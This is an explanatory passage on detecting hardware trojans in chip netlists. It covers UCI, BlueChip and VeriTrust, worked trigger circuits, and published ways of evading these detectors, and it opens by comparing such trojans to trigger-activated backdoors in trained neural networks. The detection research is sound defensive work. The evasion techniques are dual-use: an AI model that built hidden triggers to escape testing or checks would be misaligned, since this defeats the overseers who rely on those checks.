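# Finding dormant logic in circuits, and what it suggests for rarely used mechanisms in trained networks

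## What is dormant circuitry, and why do normal tests miss it?

Dormant circuitry is logic in a computer chip that has no visible effect under ordinary conditions. Much of it is legitimate, because a processor needs circuits for errors and special modes that may never arise during testing. But a dormant circuit can also be a hardware trojan, which is logic that someone adds to a design to make the chip misbehave under a condition they choose. Until that condition holds, the chip works as its buyers expect. Between 2010 and 2013, computer scientists published three methods for searching a design for such logic before manufacture: unused-circuit identification (UCI), VeriTrust and FANCI. A trained neural network can similarly contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor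 for much the same reason that it misses a trojan.

### Gates, registers and netlists

A digital circuit is built from gates, which take in and put out signals that are either 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A truth table describes a circuit completely by listing its output for every combination of inputs. For a circuit with n inputs, the table has 2^n rows, which is four for two inputs, 16 for four, and about a million for twenty.

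Combinational logic contains only gates, and its output depends only on its present inputs. A chip also needs memory, which registers provide by storing values from one clock cycle to the next. Logic that contains registers is called sequential, and its output can depend on events many cycles earlier. A trojan can therefore respond to a sequence of events as well as to a single value.

Designers write a modern processor in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Software then translates that code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires joining them. A net is one wire together with everything attached to it. Industrial chips have hundreds of thousands to millions of nets, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025).

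Before a chip is manufactured, the design team runs verification tests, which are simulations that feed inputs to the design and compare the outputs with the specification. For a processor, the inputs are sequences of instructions and the outputs are the contents of registers and memory, as Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) explain in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, the paper that introduced UCI. These tests are good at showing whether a chip does what it should, but *VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) points out that engineers do not write them to check whether it also does something else.

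### Trigger and payload

A trojan has a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm once that condition holds. King, Tucek and colleagues (2008), in *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware*, built working examples inside Leon3, an open-source processor, and ran them on a reprogrammable chip under Linux. In one design, the trigger is a particular sequence of bytes on the processor's data bus, and the payload switches off the check that keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory. Together they add 959 gates to a processor of 1,787,958, an increase of 0.05%.

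A more ambitious design added 1,341 gates, or 0.08%, and gave the processor a hidden mode in which attackers can run their own software. King and colleagues used it to build a login backdoor. The attacker sends the machine an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to inspect the packet before discarding it, and this inspection triggers the processor to silently load new instructions from the packet. From then on, the password "letmein" opens any account, including the administrator's. The hardware change added 117 lines of design code to the original 11,195, so a reviewer would have to find about one line in a hundred without knowing what it does.

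### Who could insert one

Hicks and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. One or a few disgruntled employees of a design company might slip a trojan into the design before its final checks, or an outside supplier might hide one in a ready-made block of circuitry that chip makers license and combine with their own work. Hicks and colleagues assumed that neither kind of attacker could corrupt the verification tests, which a separate group of engineers typically runs.

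In *VeriTrust*, Zhang and colleagues adopted this threat model and made explicit a further assumption that the tests catch any trojan that goes off while they run. This assumption lets them treat everything the circuit did under test as clean and suspect only the rest. FANCI runs no tests, so a defender can use it even without trusting the people who do the testing.

All three methods look for trojans that are already in the design. A factory could instead alter the chip during manufacture. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) assume that the finished design is clean and that someone then swaps one standard component for another that looks the same under an electron microscope but computes a different function. The designers' netlist would not contain the swap, so analyzing it could not help. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously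 Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) list seven combinations of trusted and untrusted parties among the supplier of circuit blocks, the chip's developer and the factory. The factory is trusted in only three.

Zhang and colleagues think a trojan is much more likely to be inserted during design than during manufacturing, since design-time insertion requires no access to a factory. That is plausible, but they base it on how easy the attack would be, without a count of incidents. Krieg (2023) wrote in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* that nobody had yet reported a real hardware trojan attack. The closest thing to a counterexample is an undocumented access key that two researchers found in a military-grade chip, and the manufacturer said the key was for failure analysis.

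### Why testing fails

If a trigger compares a 64-bit input with one fixed value, a random input matches with probability 2^-64, or about one in 18 billion billion. A team that tried a billion random inputs every second for a year would have roughly one chance in 585 of hitting the value, and software simulation of a large chip runs far more slowly than that. An attacker can make the trigger even rarer with very little extra hardware, since each further bit in the comparison adds about one gate and halves the chance of a match. Hicks and colleagues mention a trigger that responds to a 128-bit value, which a random input would match with probability 2^-128.

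In practice, engineers choose verification inputs that exercise the features in the specification, rather than random ones. But the trigger value appears nowhere in the specification, and the attacker can pick one that no test is likely to contain. *DeTrust*, a 2014 paper by Zhang, Yuan and Xu on evading the detection methods, assumes an even stronger attacker, who cannot change the tests but may know everything about them.

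A team also can't test every possible state. King and colleagues calculate that a modest processor with 16 registers of 32 bits, a 16-kilobyte instruction cache and a 64-kilobyte data cache has at least 2^655,872 possible states, since each stored bit can be 0 or 1. In principle, a team could instead prove mathematically that the design matches a trusted description of what it should do. But in 2014 Zhang and colleagues judged full proofs of this kind computationally infeasible for large circuits, and noted that a trusted description may not exist.

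### Looking for silence

If a trojan changes no output during testing, the netlist still contains gates or inputs with little effect on the outputs, and one can look for those without knowing the trigger or the payload. UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI all do this, but they define "little effect" differently. UCI flags logic that, as far as the tests show, a plain wire could replace. VeriTrust flags inputs that the circuit's tested behaviour does not need, and FANCI calculates how often an input can change an output. UCI and VeriTrust are dynamic analyses, which examine what a design does while tests run, whereas FANCI is a static analysis, which examines the design without running it.

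Harmless logic can be silent too, so any such method will flag some of it (false positives). Someone has to inspect every flagged wire by reading code or running more simulations, and in a design with a million wires, even a small false positive rate creates a lot of work. Engineers can set the method to flag less, but then it is more likely to miss trojans (false negatives).

A very small circuit is enough to compare the methods on. It comes from *DeTrust*, where Zhang and colleagues use it to illustrate all three. The normal function has two inputs, d1 and d2:

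f = d1 AND d2

The attacker adds two trigger inputs, t1 and t2, and the circuit becomes:

f = (d1 AND d2) OR (t1 AND t2 AND d2)

With four inputs the truth table has 16 rows. Each setting of d1 and d2 appears in four of them, once with the trigger on (t1 = t2 = 1) and three times with it off. The three rows with the trigger off always have the same output, so the table below combines them.

| Setting of d1 and d2 | f with the trigger off (three rows each) | f with the trigger on (one row each) |
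|---|---|---|
| d1 = 0, d2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d1 = 0, d2 = 1 | 0 | 1, output differs |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the 12 rows with the trigger off, f equals d1 AND d2. In the four rows with the trigger on, the circuit outputs d2, which differs from d1 AND d2 only when d1 = 0 and d2 = 1. A test can therefore switch the trigger on and still produce the correct output, as it would in three of those four rows. The assumption that tests catch any trojan that goes off during them holds here only if "goes off" means that the output changes.

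Random inputs would produce the wrong row once in 16 tries, which is too often for any attacker to accept. In a realistic design, t1 and t2 would be outputs of larger circuits. If each became 1 only when its own 32-bit input matched one particular value, both would be 1 with probability 2^-64, and the table above would still describe f correctly.

### Replacing a function or adding to it

*VeriTrust* divides trojans into two types. A bug-based trojan removes some of the circuit's normal function. Starting again from d1 AND d2, an attacker might put an inverter on d1, so that the circuit computes (NOT d1) AND d2. The truth table still has four rows, but two of them are now wrong. Apart from being deliberate, this is an ordinary design bug, and thorough verification tests will probably find it.

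A parasite-based trojan adds malicious behaviour to a circuit without changing its normal function, as in the 16-row circuit. The extra inputs enlarge the truth table, and the malicious behaviour occupies rows that the specification doesn't cover. Attackers have an obvious reason to prefer this type, since the normal function still works, and nearly all trojans in the research literature belong to it. VeriTrust is designed to find only parasite-based trojans.

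The line between the types is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Zhang and colleagues allow that an input with a normal function can also serve as a trigger input. For example, a circuit might misbehave on only one of the 2^64 values of an ordinary data input. Strictly speaking, this circuit is bug-based because it has lost one row of its normal function, but tests are no more likely to hit that row than to set off a parasite.

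### The Trust-Hub benchmarks

Researchers have no real attacks to study, so they need invented ones. In the early years, most groups tested their detection methods on trojans they had made themselves, using their own assumptions and measures of success, so nobody could compare the results. Shakya and colleagues say this is why they built a common set of benchmarks, which researchers share through the Trust-Hub website. They looked for parts of existing circuits where a trojan would be hard to detect and inserted trojans there by hand. Krieg counted 106 benchmarks in 17 classes of design, including encryption circuits, small microcontrollers and a serial-port controller.

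Trust-Hub became the standard test for trojan detection, but Krieg found it weak. He examined 83 of its benchmarks and checked whether each one worked as specified, did real harm, stayed hidden, and survived translation into gates. Only three passed all four tests. Some of the failures don't matter for methods that analyze netlists. For example, one encryption benchmark failed partly because the infected version came with five extra files, which would alert a human buyer. A more serious problem is that the malicious code in many benchmarks cannot be turned into hardware at all, so there is no trojan circuit to find.

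The collection is also repetitive, because many of its entries are the same host circuit with a different trojan inside. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 16 netlists built on five host circuits, with 340 trojan gates among 49,124 in total. They trained a standard machine-learning classifier to pick out the trojan gates and measured its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The classifier scored 0.914 when gates from the same host circuit appeared in both the training and the test data, but only 0.460 when every version of a host circuit was held back for testing. UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI don't learn from examples, so repetition can't raise their scores in this way. Even so, success on several versions of one host is weaker evidence than success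 on the same number of different hosts. The size of the benchmarks is a further concern for all of these methods, since Popryho and colleagues describe the public benchmarks as hand-crafted and much smaller than industrial chips.

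## How does unused-circuit identification work, and why can more testing weaken it?

Programmers use code coverage, the percentage of lines that run at least once during testing, to find code their tests miss. Chip designs are also written as code, so a designer could look for trojans by flagging every line that the verification tests don't run. Hicks and colleagues considered this method before choosing UCI, but rejected it because an attacker can write a trojan in which every line runs during testing.

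### Full coverage without an attack

Their example is a circuit of three multiplexers. A multiplexer has two data inputs and a control input. Its output copies one data input when the control is 0 and the other when the control is 1. In this circuit, the wire Good carries the correct value and the wire Attack carries the malicious one. Two control signals, c0 and c1, choose between them:

- X copies Good if c0 = 0, and Attack if c0 = 1.
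- Y copies Good if c1 = 0, and Attack if c1 = 1.
- Out copies X if c0 = 0, and Y if c0 = 1.

Attack reaches Out only when both controls are 1. Suppose the tests use only the other three settings, 00, 01 and 10. Together they select both inputs of every multiplexer, so coverage is complete, yet Out equals Good every time. Attack reaches X and Y, but the last multiplexer discards it. Hicks and colleagues built some of their own trojans this way and confirmed that coverage missed them.

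Coverage does catch trojans that weren't designed to evade it. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated VeriTrust in 2013, they also tried six coverage measures on 12 trojans written in the usual style. Line coverage and three other measures each caught 11 of them, while the remaining two measures caught two and one. Of another 12 trojans written to escape this kind of detection, no measure caught more than two. Coverage is therefore useful only as an easy first check. It records whether a line ran, but a trojan can run any number of times and stay hidden as long as it changes no output.

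### The UCI algorithm

UCI compares values instead of counting lines. It has two steps:

1. Work out from the design code which signals depend on which, and list every data-flow pair. This is a source signal together with a sink signal whose value depends on it, either directly or through other signals.
2. Simulate the verification tests. In every clock cycle, compare the two signals of each pair still on the list, and strike out any pair whose values differ.

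The pairs that remain at the end are suspicious. If there are registers between the two signals, a value needs several cycles to pass through, so UCI compares the sink with the value that the source had that many cycles earlier. With k registers on the way, a pair (s, t) stays on the list only if

t(c) = s(c − k)

for every cycle c of every test. A plain wire, with k registers in it, could then replace all the logic between s and t, and every test would still give the same result.

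A single difference permanently clears a pair. Hicks and colleagues argue that a difference proves the logic in between had an effect, and that the tests have verified this effect against the specification. The method needs only the tests that the design team has already written.

The multiplexer circuit starts with eight pairs. Good and Attack each pair with X, Y and Out, which makes six, and X and Y each pair with Out. The control signals form no pairs because the first version of the software left multiplexer controls out of its analysis. For simplicity, we assume that Good and Attack never carry the same value. The three test settings then shorten the list as follows.

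| c0, c1 | X | Y | Out | Pairs struck out | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Good | Good | Good | (Attack, X), (Attack, Y), (Attack, Out) | 5 |
| 0, 1 | Good | Attack | Good | (Good, Y), (Y, Out) | 3 |
| 1, 0 | Attack | Good | Good | (Good, X), (X, Out) | 1 |

Only (Good, Out) is left. Joining those two wires directly would bypass all three multiplexers and cut the attack off from the output, without changing the result of any test.

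The same rule works on the 16-row circuit, f = (d1 AND d2) OR (t1 AND t2 AND d2). Here h is the output of the first AND gate, and m is the output of the second, which has three inputs. The four inputs, h, m and f give 11 pairs. If the tests cover all 12 rows in which the trigger is off, ten of the pairs differ in at least one row. For example, d1 and f differ when d1 = 1 and d2 = 0. Only (h, f) never differs, because f equals d1 AND d2 in all 12 rows. Zhang and colleagues point out in *DeTrust* that UCI is certain to flag this pair unless the tests activate the trojan.

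In the realistic version, where t1 and t2 each depend on a 32-bit match, the tests would probably never set either of them to 1. Then t1, t2 and m would all be 0 throughout, so UCI would also flag (t1, m) and (t2, m). Both pairs also lead directly to the trojan, and UCI would flag them only because the tests are less thorough.

### Three trojans in the Leon3 processor

Hicks and colleagues tried UCI on the core of Leon3, the processor that King's group had used in 2008. They inserted three trojans, one at a time. The first, privilege escalation, gives an ordinary program the powers of the operating system when a particular sequence of instructions runs. The second, memory redirection, is triggered by a certain sequence of bytes on its way to memory and reads the bytes that follow as an address. The next program to read that block of memory receives the contents of the attacker's address instead.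 The third is the trigger of the hidden mode that King's group had built, without the malicious software that the mode would run.

They first ran the tests that came with the Leon3 design, then the official certification suite for SPARC (the instruction set that Leon3 implements), and finally five tests they wrote themselves to fill gaps in the other two sets. The table gives the number of pairs on the list at each stage, with the number belonging to the trojan in parentheses.

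| Trojan | Before testing | Leon3 tests | + SPARC tests | + five more tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 3,046 (2) | 103 (1) | 87 (1) | 39 (1) |
| Memory redirection | 3,098 (54) | 110 (8) | 94 (8) | 46 (8) |
| Hidden mode | 3,051 (8) | 103 (1) | 87 (1) | 39 (1) |

UCI found all three trojans. In each case, 38 harmless pairs remained at the end, out of about 3,040 at the start. For these trojans, extra testing only helped, because it removed false positives and left at least one pair that identified the trojan.

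Three trojans in one processor are limited evidence, especially when the same people wrote the trojans and the detector. But in the independent 2013 experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran UCI on 33 trojans, using a different processor and 17 test cases, and it caught all 17 trojans that had a conventional design. The results for the other 16 were very different, for reasons Hicks's own group had already discovered.

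### BlueChip: removing what UCI flags

Someone would normally have to inspect the 38 harmless pairs along with the malicious one. BlueChip, the larger system for which Hicks and colleagues invented UCI, avoids this work by removing everything on the list automatically. It connects the source of each flagged pair to the sink with a wire, so the rest of the processor receives only the wire's value. The value the original logic would have produced goes to a separate comparison circuit. If the two values differ, the processor is about to enter a state it never entered during testing. BlueChip then raises an exception, which makes the processor stop its current work and transfer control to a program in the operating system.

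This program emulates the interrupted instruction by computing its result in software, as defined by the published instruction set, and then moves on to the next one. Computers without floating-point hardware have long handled floating-point instructions in a similar way. Because the emulator works from the processor's specification, it doesn't require information about what the removed circuit did. The emulator is 1,759 lines of code and took about a week to write.

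At first, the emulator sometimes got stuck in a loop. The hidden-mode trojan reacted to one particular value on its way to memory, and BlueChip had replaced this trigger with an exception. When a program stored that value, the emulator repeated the store in the same way and raised the exception again. Hicks and colleagues fixed this by having the emulator produce each result with different operations. For instance, it computes an OR from XOR and NAND operations, and stores a whole word one byte at a time.

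Across three everyday tasks (fetching a web page, compiling a program and decompressing an image), the added hardware slowed the processor by only about 1.4% on average, and the emulation slowed it by another 0.3%. Hicks and colleagues report that exceptions occurred at most about once every 200 milliseconds. Most came from compilation, which often switches between ordinary programs and the operating system. Many of the remaining pairs involve this switch, which suggests that the tests had exercised that part of the processor least.

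BlueChip makes false positives much less serious. Flagging a harmless circuit slows the system slightly instead of taking up an engineer's time, so the defender can flag many circuits. False negatives are as serious as before, because BlueChip leaves alone anything that UCI does not flag.

BlueChip prevented all three attacks, but the system recovered from only two. In the memory redirection trojan, the signal that clears the processor's unfinished work did not reset the attacker's registers. The trojan therefore stayed triggered, and the same exception recurred endlessly. The attacker could no longer reach protected memory, but anyone who knew the trigger could still have frozen the machine. Hicks and colleagues thought a more thorough recovery mechanism would solve this.

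### Trojans with no idle wire

Hicks and colleagues had listed three ways an attacker might get past UCI: corrupting the tests, tampering only with outputs that the tests do not check, or acting entirely through the multiplexer controls that the software ignored. A year later, *Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) described a more basic weakness. Hicks and King, two of its four authors, had helped to design UCI.

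A computer systematically built small circuits and kept those with three properties. First, the circuit has two trigger inputs, which make no difference to the output unless both are 1. Second, setting both to 1 can change the output. Third, no two connected signals in the circuit are equal for every input that leaves the trigger off. UCI flags nothing in a circuit with the third property if the tests are thorough enough to reveal all the differences.

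The search covered circuits with one or two ordinary inputs. It was meant to stop at three gates, though it also found some larger circuits, and each run was limited to ten minutes. It still found 2,317 circuits, the smallest with only two gates. Together they compute 75 different functions, out of at most 256 that could satisfy the first two properties with so few inputs, however large the circuit. An attacker therefore has a good chance of finding a circuit that fits where the trojan has to go.

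These circuits violate an assumption that UCI relies on. UCI looks for two connected signals that are always equal during the tests, and it works only if a trojan that changes no output during the tests produces such a pair. The 16-row circuit does produce one, because one gate computes the normal result, d1 AND d2, on its own wire, and the malicious part comes in afterwards. That wire must equal the output as long as the trigger is off. But a circuit can compute its normal and malicious functions with the same gates, so that no single wire inside it carries the normal result. All of its gates do useful work during the tests, and only the combination of values that causes the harm never occurs.

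The rule for striking out pairs fails for the same reason. If two signals differ in one test, the logic between them did something legitimate in that test, but it could still do something else.

Whether UCI flags a circuit therefore depends on the choice of gates as well as on what the circuit computes. In *VeriTrust*, Zhang and colleagues give two circuits with the same truth table, including the malicious rows, and UCI can detect only one of them. An attacker can thus keep the trigger and payload and evade UCI by changing only the wiring.

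Sturton and colleagues also showed that the weakness can be exploited in a full processor. They gave Leon3 a privilege escalation trojan like the one UCI had caught in 2010, which added a net 12 lines of code. The modified processor passed the SPARC certification tests and ran Linux, and an ordinary program could use the trojan to gain the operating system's privileges. UCI did not flag the trojan, so BlueChip would have left it in place. The team also checked that none of UCI's false positives included part of the trojan, since an engineer inspecting those might have found it by luck.

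UCI at first flagged two of the trojan's signals, which were always 0 because the tests never used the instruction that Sturton and colleagues had chosen as the trigger. They added a single use of the instruction to the tests, and UCI no longer flagged the trojan. This broke their own rule that the attacker cannot change the tests. They reply that a better choice of instruction would have made the change unnecessary, which is fair, since they assume an attacker who may know what the tests contain. Still, the change made their demonstration slightly easier than a real attack.

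### Repairs that did not work

Sturton and colleagues considered three ways of strengthening UCI. The simplest was to include the multiplexer controls, as Hicks and colleagues had suggested in 2010. This makes no difference to the Leon3 trojan, which contains no multiplexers. It also doesn't help with the 2,317 small circuits, because the search had already treated every gate's output as dependent on all of its inputs, including the controls.

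A multiplexer combines several simpler gates, so it might also hide internal signals that would reveal the trojan. Translating the design into basic gates before running UCI would expose those signals, but circuits can evade UCI without multiplexers. The Leon3 trojan uses only AND, OR and NOT gates, and further searches found evasive circuits made of NAND gates alone. Sturton and colleagues then searched all ten pairs of five gate types, and every pair produced circuits that UCI would miss.

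The most ambitious proposed repair was to widen UCI's definition of unused logic to include logic that a single gate could replace, as well as logic that a wire could replace. That would catch many of the small circuits, whose normal function is often just an AND. Sturton and colleagues also found a counterexample to this definition, a circuit of multiplexers in which replacing any part with a single multiplexer would change the normal output.

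The search could extend to logic that two or three gates could replace, but each extra gate adds many more combinations of signals to compare, and nothing suggests that attackers would run out of larger circuits. Zhang and colleagues similarly observed in 2013 that "unused circuit" has no rigorous definition, and that how well a detector works depends heavily on which of the many possible definitions it uses. Their own method and FANCI both start from a different definition, and FANCI's designers later reported that it catches Sturton's circuits.

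### How an extra test can clear a guilty pair

The problem with the trigger instruction is an example of a general property of UCI: adding tests can shorten the list of suspicious pairs but never lengthen it. With no tests, UCI flags everything, including trojans. Each new test may remove pairs, and nothing ensures that those pairs are harmless. For a fixed trojan, an additional test can therefore turn a correct detection into a miss, but never the reverse. Sturton and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since engineers usually expect a security check to improve with better tests.

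More testing can make UCI miss a trojan without triggering it. Suppose that a random test triggers a trojan with probability p, and that UCI would flag the trojan through only one pair of signals, which differ on a random test with probability q. After n independent tests, the chance that testing has triggered the trojan is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the chance that the pair is still on UCI's list is about (1 − q)^n. If p = 2^-64 and q = 1/1,000, the pair has about a 37% chance of still being on the list after 1,000 tests. After 10,000 tests, that chance is about one in 22,000, while the chance that the trojan has been triggered is still less than one in a million billion.

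Ordinary testing does improve with every test, as Sturton and colleagues stress, because each one is another chance to see the trojan misbehave. To escape both kinds of detection, the trojan must stay off during the tests, yet the tests must exercise its parts enough to take them off the list. These requirements conflict somewhat, since parts that are rarely active are more likely to stay on the list. But the figures above show that a trojan can meet both by a wide margin. Sturton and colleagues describe versions of their trojan with longer triggers, which an attacker could expect to survive almost any amount of testing.

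Experiments support this. In *On Hardware Trojan Design and Implementation at Register-Transfer Level*, Zhang and Xu (2013) counted how many of 24 evasive trojans UCI and six coverage measures could detect as they added test cases. The count was zero by the time all 12 test cases had run. In the 2013 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, UCI caught two of the 16 trojans of an evasive type, and only because the 17 test cases were not thorough enough. In one of the two, part of the trigger was so hard to activate that its signal stayed constant in every test.

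The paradox does not affect every trojan. When the normal result has its own wire, as in the 16-row circuit, no test can rule out the trojan's signal pair without triggering the trojan and producing a wrong output, so more testing removes only false positives. This happened in the 2010 Leon3 experiment, where all three trojans were of this kind. Its results were accurate but could not have revealed the problem.

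Running fewer tests would leave too many pairs on the list. In the Leon3 experiment, the list contained over 3,000 pairs before testing, and inspecting them all would save an engineer little work compared with reading the whole design. BlueChip could in principle remove them all, but it would then raise an exception whenever the processor did something the tests had skipped, even something ordinary.

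### What tests leave undefined

The second general argument in *Defeating UCI* applies to any detector that relies on tests to define what a circuit should do. A set of tests specifies the correct output only for the inputs it contains, which for a microprocessor leaves out almost every possible input. If the circuit does something unexpected on an untested input, the tests cannot be used to determine whether it is a trojan, a bug or a legitimate feature that nobody tested. One could define malicious behaviour as anything outside a complete specification, but Sturton and colleagues argue that it is unclear how to define it at all without one.

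They illustrate this with a single AND gate, which nobody can call harmless or malicious without knowing what the designer wanted in its place. Their own search had the same problem, because a program needs an objective test to sort circuits into malicious and harmless. They solved it by considering only circuits with separate trigger inputs that do nothing until they all take their special values. Such a circuit has hidden behaviour by any reasonable standard. But they warn that real attackers need not use separate trigger inputs. To recognise a trojan that uses only ordinary inputs, you would have to know the intended output for the combination that sets it off.

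A better specification would help only in part, since specifications also have gaps. Fern (2017) gives as examples the signals in a processor's floating-point unit while the processor executes a branch instruction, the data lines of a bus during idle cycles, and unassigned addresses. The values there normally don't matter, so designers leave them unspecified. Specifying everything is often impossible, and otherwise takes a great deal of work. Verification teams ignore these cases to save effort, so a trojan can use them without violating the specification.

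Detection may still be possible, but a detector needs some other source of information about what counts as wrong. Sturton and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a detector name the class of trojans it covers and explain why that class is sufficient. UCI implicitly covered trojans whose circuitry stays inactive during testing, and the 2,317 circuits fall outside that class because their gates are active. Another option is to write a complete specification for a small, critical part of the chip and prove that the design meets it. A proof covering only the logic that grants operating-system powers would have exposed Sturton and colleagues' own Leon3 trojan.

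Ten years later, Hicks took up the first recommendation with a new group that included Trippel and Shin. *Bomberman* targets only "ticking timebombs", trojans whose triggers advance towards activation the longer the chip runs, rather than trying to detect all trojans with one method. By the paper's definition, the stored value that tracks this progress never repeats until the chip resets, and never runs through all its possible values without setting off the trojan. Bomberman first treats every register, and every connected group of registers, as suspicious. It clears a register or group when tests show it repeating a value or running through all its possible values without setting off a trojan.

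Like UCI, this method eliminates suspects by testing, but its criterion for ruling out a register follows from the definition of the trojan. A register that repeats a value cannot be the counter of a ticking timebomb, so extra tests can remove false positives without ruling out a real counter. Trippel and colleagues planted six variants in each of four designs, including two processors, and found them all with a false positive rate below 1.2%. The guarantee does not extend to trojans outside the definition, such as those triggered by particular data, including the instruction sequences and byte values used in the attacks on Leon3.

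Proof can also replace tests when a chip's job is simple enough. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) concerns specialised circuits, such as those for encryption, in which the result of one computation should not depend on earlier ones. A trigger that waits for a sequence of earlier inputs violates this requirement, however long the sequence is, so the method can guarantee that it detects such triggers without a trusted copy of the design for comparison. A general-purpose processor has no such requirement, because its response to an instruction is supposed to depend on what it has done before.

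## How does VeriTrust find inputs that normal operation does not need?

An attacker can defeat UCI by rearranging a trojan's gates so that every gate is used during testing. VeriTrust avoids this weakness by looking for unused inputs instead of unused wiring. While a trojan stays off, the circuit produces the same output as it would without the trigger inputs, however the gates are arranged. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their 2013 method as "unused input identification".

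### Why trigger inputs become redundant

VeriTrust considers one signal at a time, along with the combinational logic that computes it. Zhang and colleagues call an input functional if the signal's normal function uses it, and a trigger input if the trojan's condition uses it. Some inputs are both. A trigger input with no normal use is a dedicated trigger input, like t1 and t2 in the 16-row circuit.

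The first lemma in VeriTrust is that every parasite-based trojan has at least one dedicated trigger input. If a trojan had none, all the signal's inputs would be functional, and the normal function would already fix the output for every combination of them. The trojan could then do harm only by changing one of those outputs. The circuit would lose part of its normal function, which would make the trojan bug-based by definition.

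The next step uses don't-cares, which are rows of a truth table whose output a designer may set freely because nothing requires a particular value there. *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the RSA cipher, whose key is always odd. An RSA circuit can output anything when the last bit of the key is 0, and design software can use this freedom to make the circuit smaller. VeriTrust uses the same kind of simplification to find trojans. It treats the malicious rows as don't-cares and checks which inputs are then unnecessary for computing the signal.

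To see why the dedicated trigger inputs drop out, write the infected circuit as

f = (NOT C AND fn) OR (C AND fm)

where C is the trigger condition, fn the normal function and fm the malicious one. Only the rows with C = 1 use fm. If those rows are free, we can put fn there instead, and the formula becomes

f = (NOT C AND fn) OR (C AND fn) = fn

C has disappeared, along with every input that only C used.

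In the 16-row circuit, C is t1 AND t2, fn is d1 AND d2, and fm is d2. The grid below shows the output for all 16 combinations, with the four malicious rows of the truth table freed.

| t1, t2 | d1, d2 = 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | free | free | free | free |

The first three lines are identical. If we fill the last one with 0, 0, 0, 1, all four are identical, so t1 and t2 no longer affect the output and the circuit simplifies to d1 AND d2.

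In practice, nobody knows which rows are malicious. VeriTrust assumes that the tests would expose any trojan they triggered, so it frees every row that the tests did not reach.

Freeing too many rows cannot hide a dedicated trigger input. To prove that a signal needs an input, the tests must cover two rows that differ only in that input and have different outputs. For t1, they cannot cover such a pair while the trojan stays off, because both rows would follow the normal function, which does not use t1. For d1, they only need to cover both values of d1 while d2 = 1 and the trigger inputs stay the same.

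VeriTrust thus avoids the paradox that weakened UCI. More tests shorten VeriTrust's list too, but under these assumptions they clear only inputs that the normal function uses. A test would have to switch the trojan on to clear t1.

### Why different gates give the same answer

Zhang and colleagues used two circuits to show that UCI's results depend on wiring. Both circuits normally compute d1 AND d2, and both switch to (NOT d1) AND d2 when t1 = t2 = 1. VeriTrust's analysis depends only on the truth table, which the two circuits share, so t1 and t2 are redundant in both.

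The malicious function doesn't change the result either. When all four inputs are 1, these two circuits output 0 and the 16-row circuit outputs 1. That row is free in every case, so all three circuits simplify to d1 AND d2. An attacker therefore can't evade VeriTrust by building the same function from other gates or by choosing another payload with the same trigger inputs.

### The tracer

In VeriTrust, a tracer records what the circuit does during the verification tests, and a checker uses this record to look for redundant inputs.

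The tracer can ignore most signals and examine only those that enter registers or leave the chip. If a trojan can manipulate one signal, it can also manipulate any signal that the first one drives, so by the first lemma the driven signal has a dedicated trigger input too.

Even for these signals, recording every row would take too much memory. A signal with 40 inputs has about a trillion rows. The tracer instead groups the rows, using two standard ways of writing a logic function. A sum of products joins AND terms with OR, and a product of sums joins OR terms with AND. For the 16-row circuit, they are:

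- f = (d1 AND d2) OR (t1 AND t2 AND d2)
- f = d2 AND (d1 OR t1) AND (d1 OR t2)

In the first form, any term that equals 1 makes the output 1, and in the second, any term that equals 0 makes the output 0. The tracer only has to record whether each term has ever had that value. Zhang and colleagues call such a term activated.

| Term | Activated when | Can happen with the trigger off? |
|---|---|---|
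| d1 AND d2 | both are 1 | yes |
| t1 AND t2 AND d2 | all three are 1 | no |
| d2 | d2 is 0 | yes |
| d1 OR t1 | both are 0 | yes |
| d1 OR t2 | both are 0 | yes |

The tracer keeps five records for this circuit instead of 16, and thorough tests leave only t1 AND t2 AND d2 unactivated. The tracer needs both forms because a trojan that wrongly outputs 1 leaves an AND term unactivated, while one that wrongly outputs 0 leaves an OR term unactivated.

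This grouping would be unsafe if a term could cover both a malicious row and a row that the tests reach with the trigger off, but Zhang and colleagues show that this cannot happen. All the rows a term covers have the same output, but a row where the trojan does harm has the opposite output from the matching rows with the trigger off. A malicious row can therefore share a term only with other rows in which the trigger is on.

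At first, tracing still slowed the tests by a factor of about 4.25. To reduce the slowdown, the tracer periodically discards terms that the tests have activated, along with the remaining terms of any signal that the checker has cleared. This leaves less to trace as testing goes on, and the full set of tests took only about 35% longer than it would have without VeriTrust.

### The checker

The checker treats the unactivated terms as don't-cares and tries up to three procedures, starting with the fastest:

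1. It deletes the unactivated terms and looks for inputs that have disappeared. In the 16-row circuit, deleting t1 AND t2 AND d2 leaves d1 AND d2, so t1 and t2 are redundant. But the result depends on how the formula is written. The same function is also (NOT t1 AND d1 AND d2) OR (NOT t2 AND d1 AND d2) OR (t1 AND t2 AND d2), and deleting the last term from that version leaves t1 and t2 in the other two.
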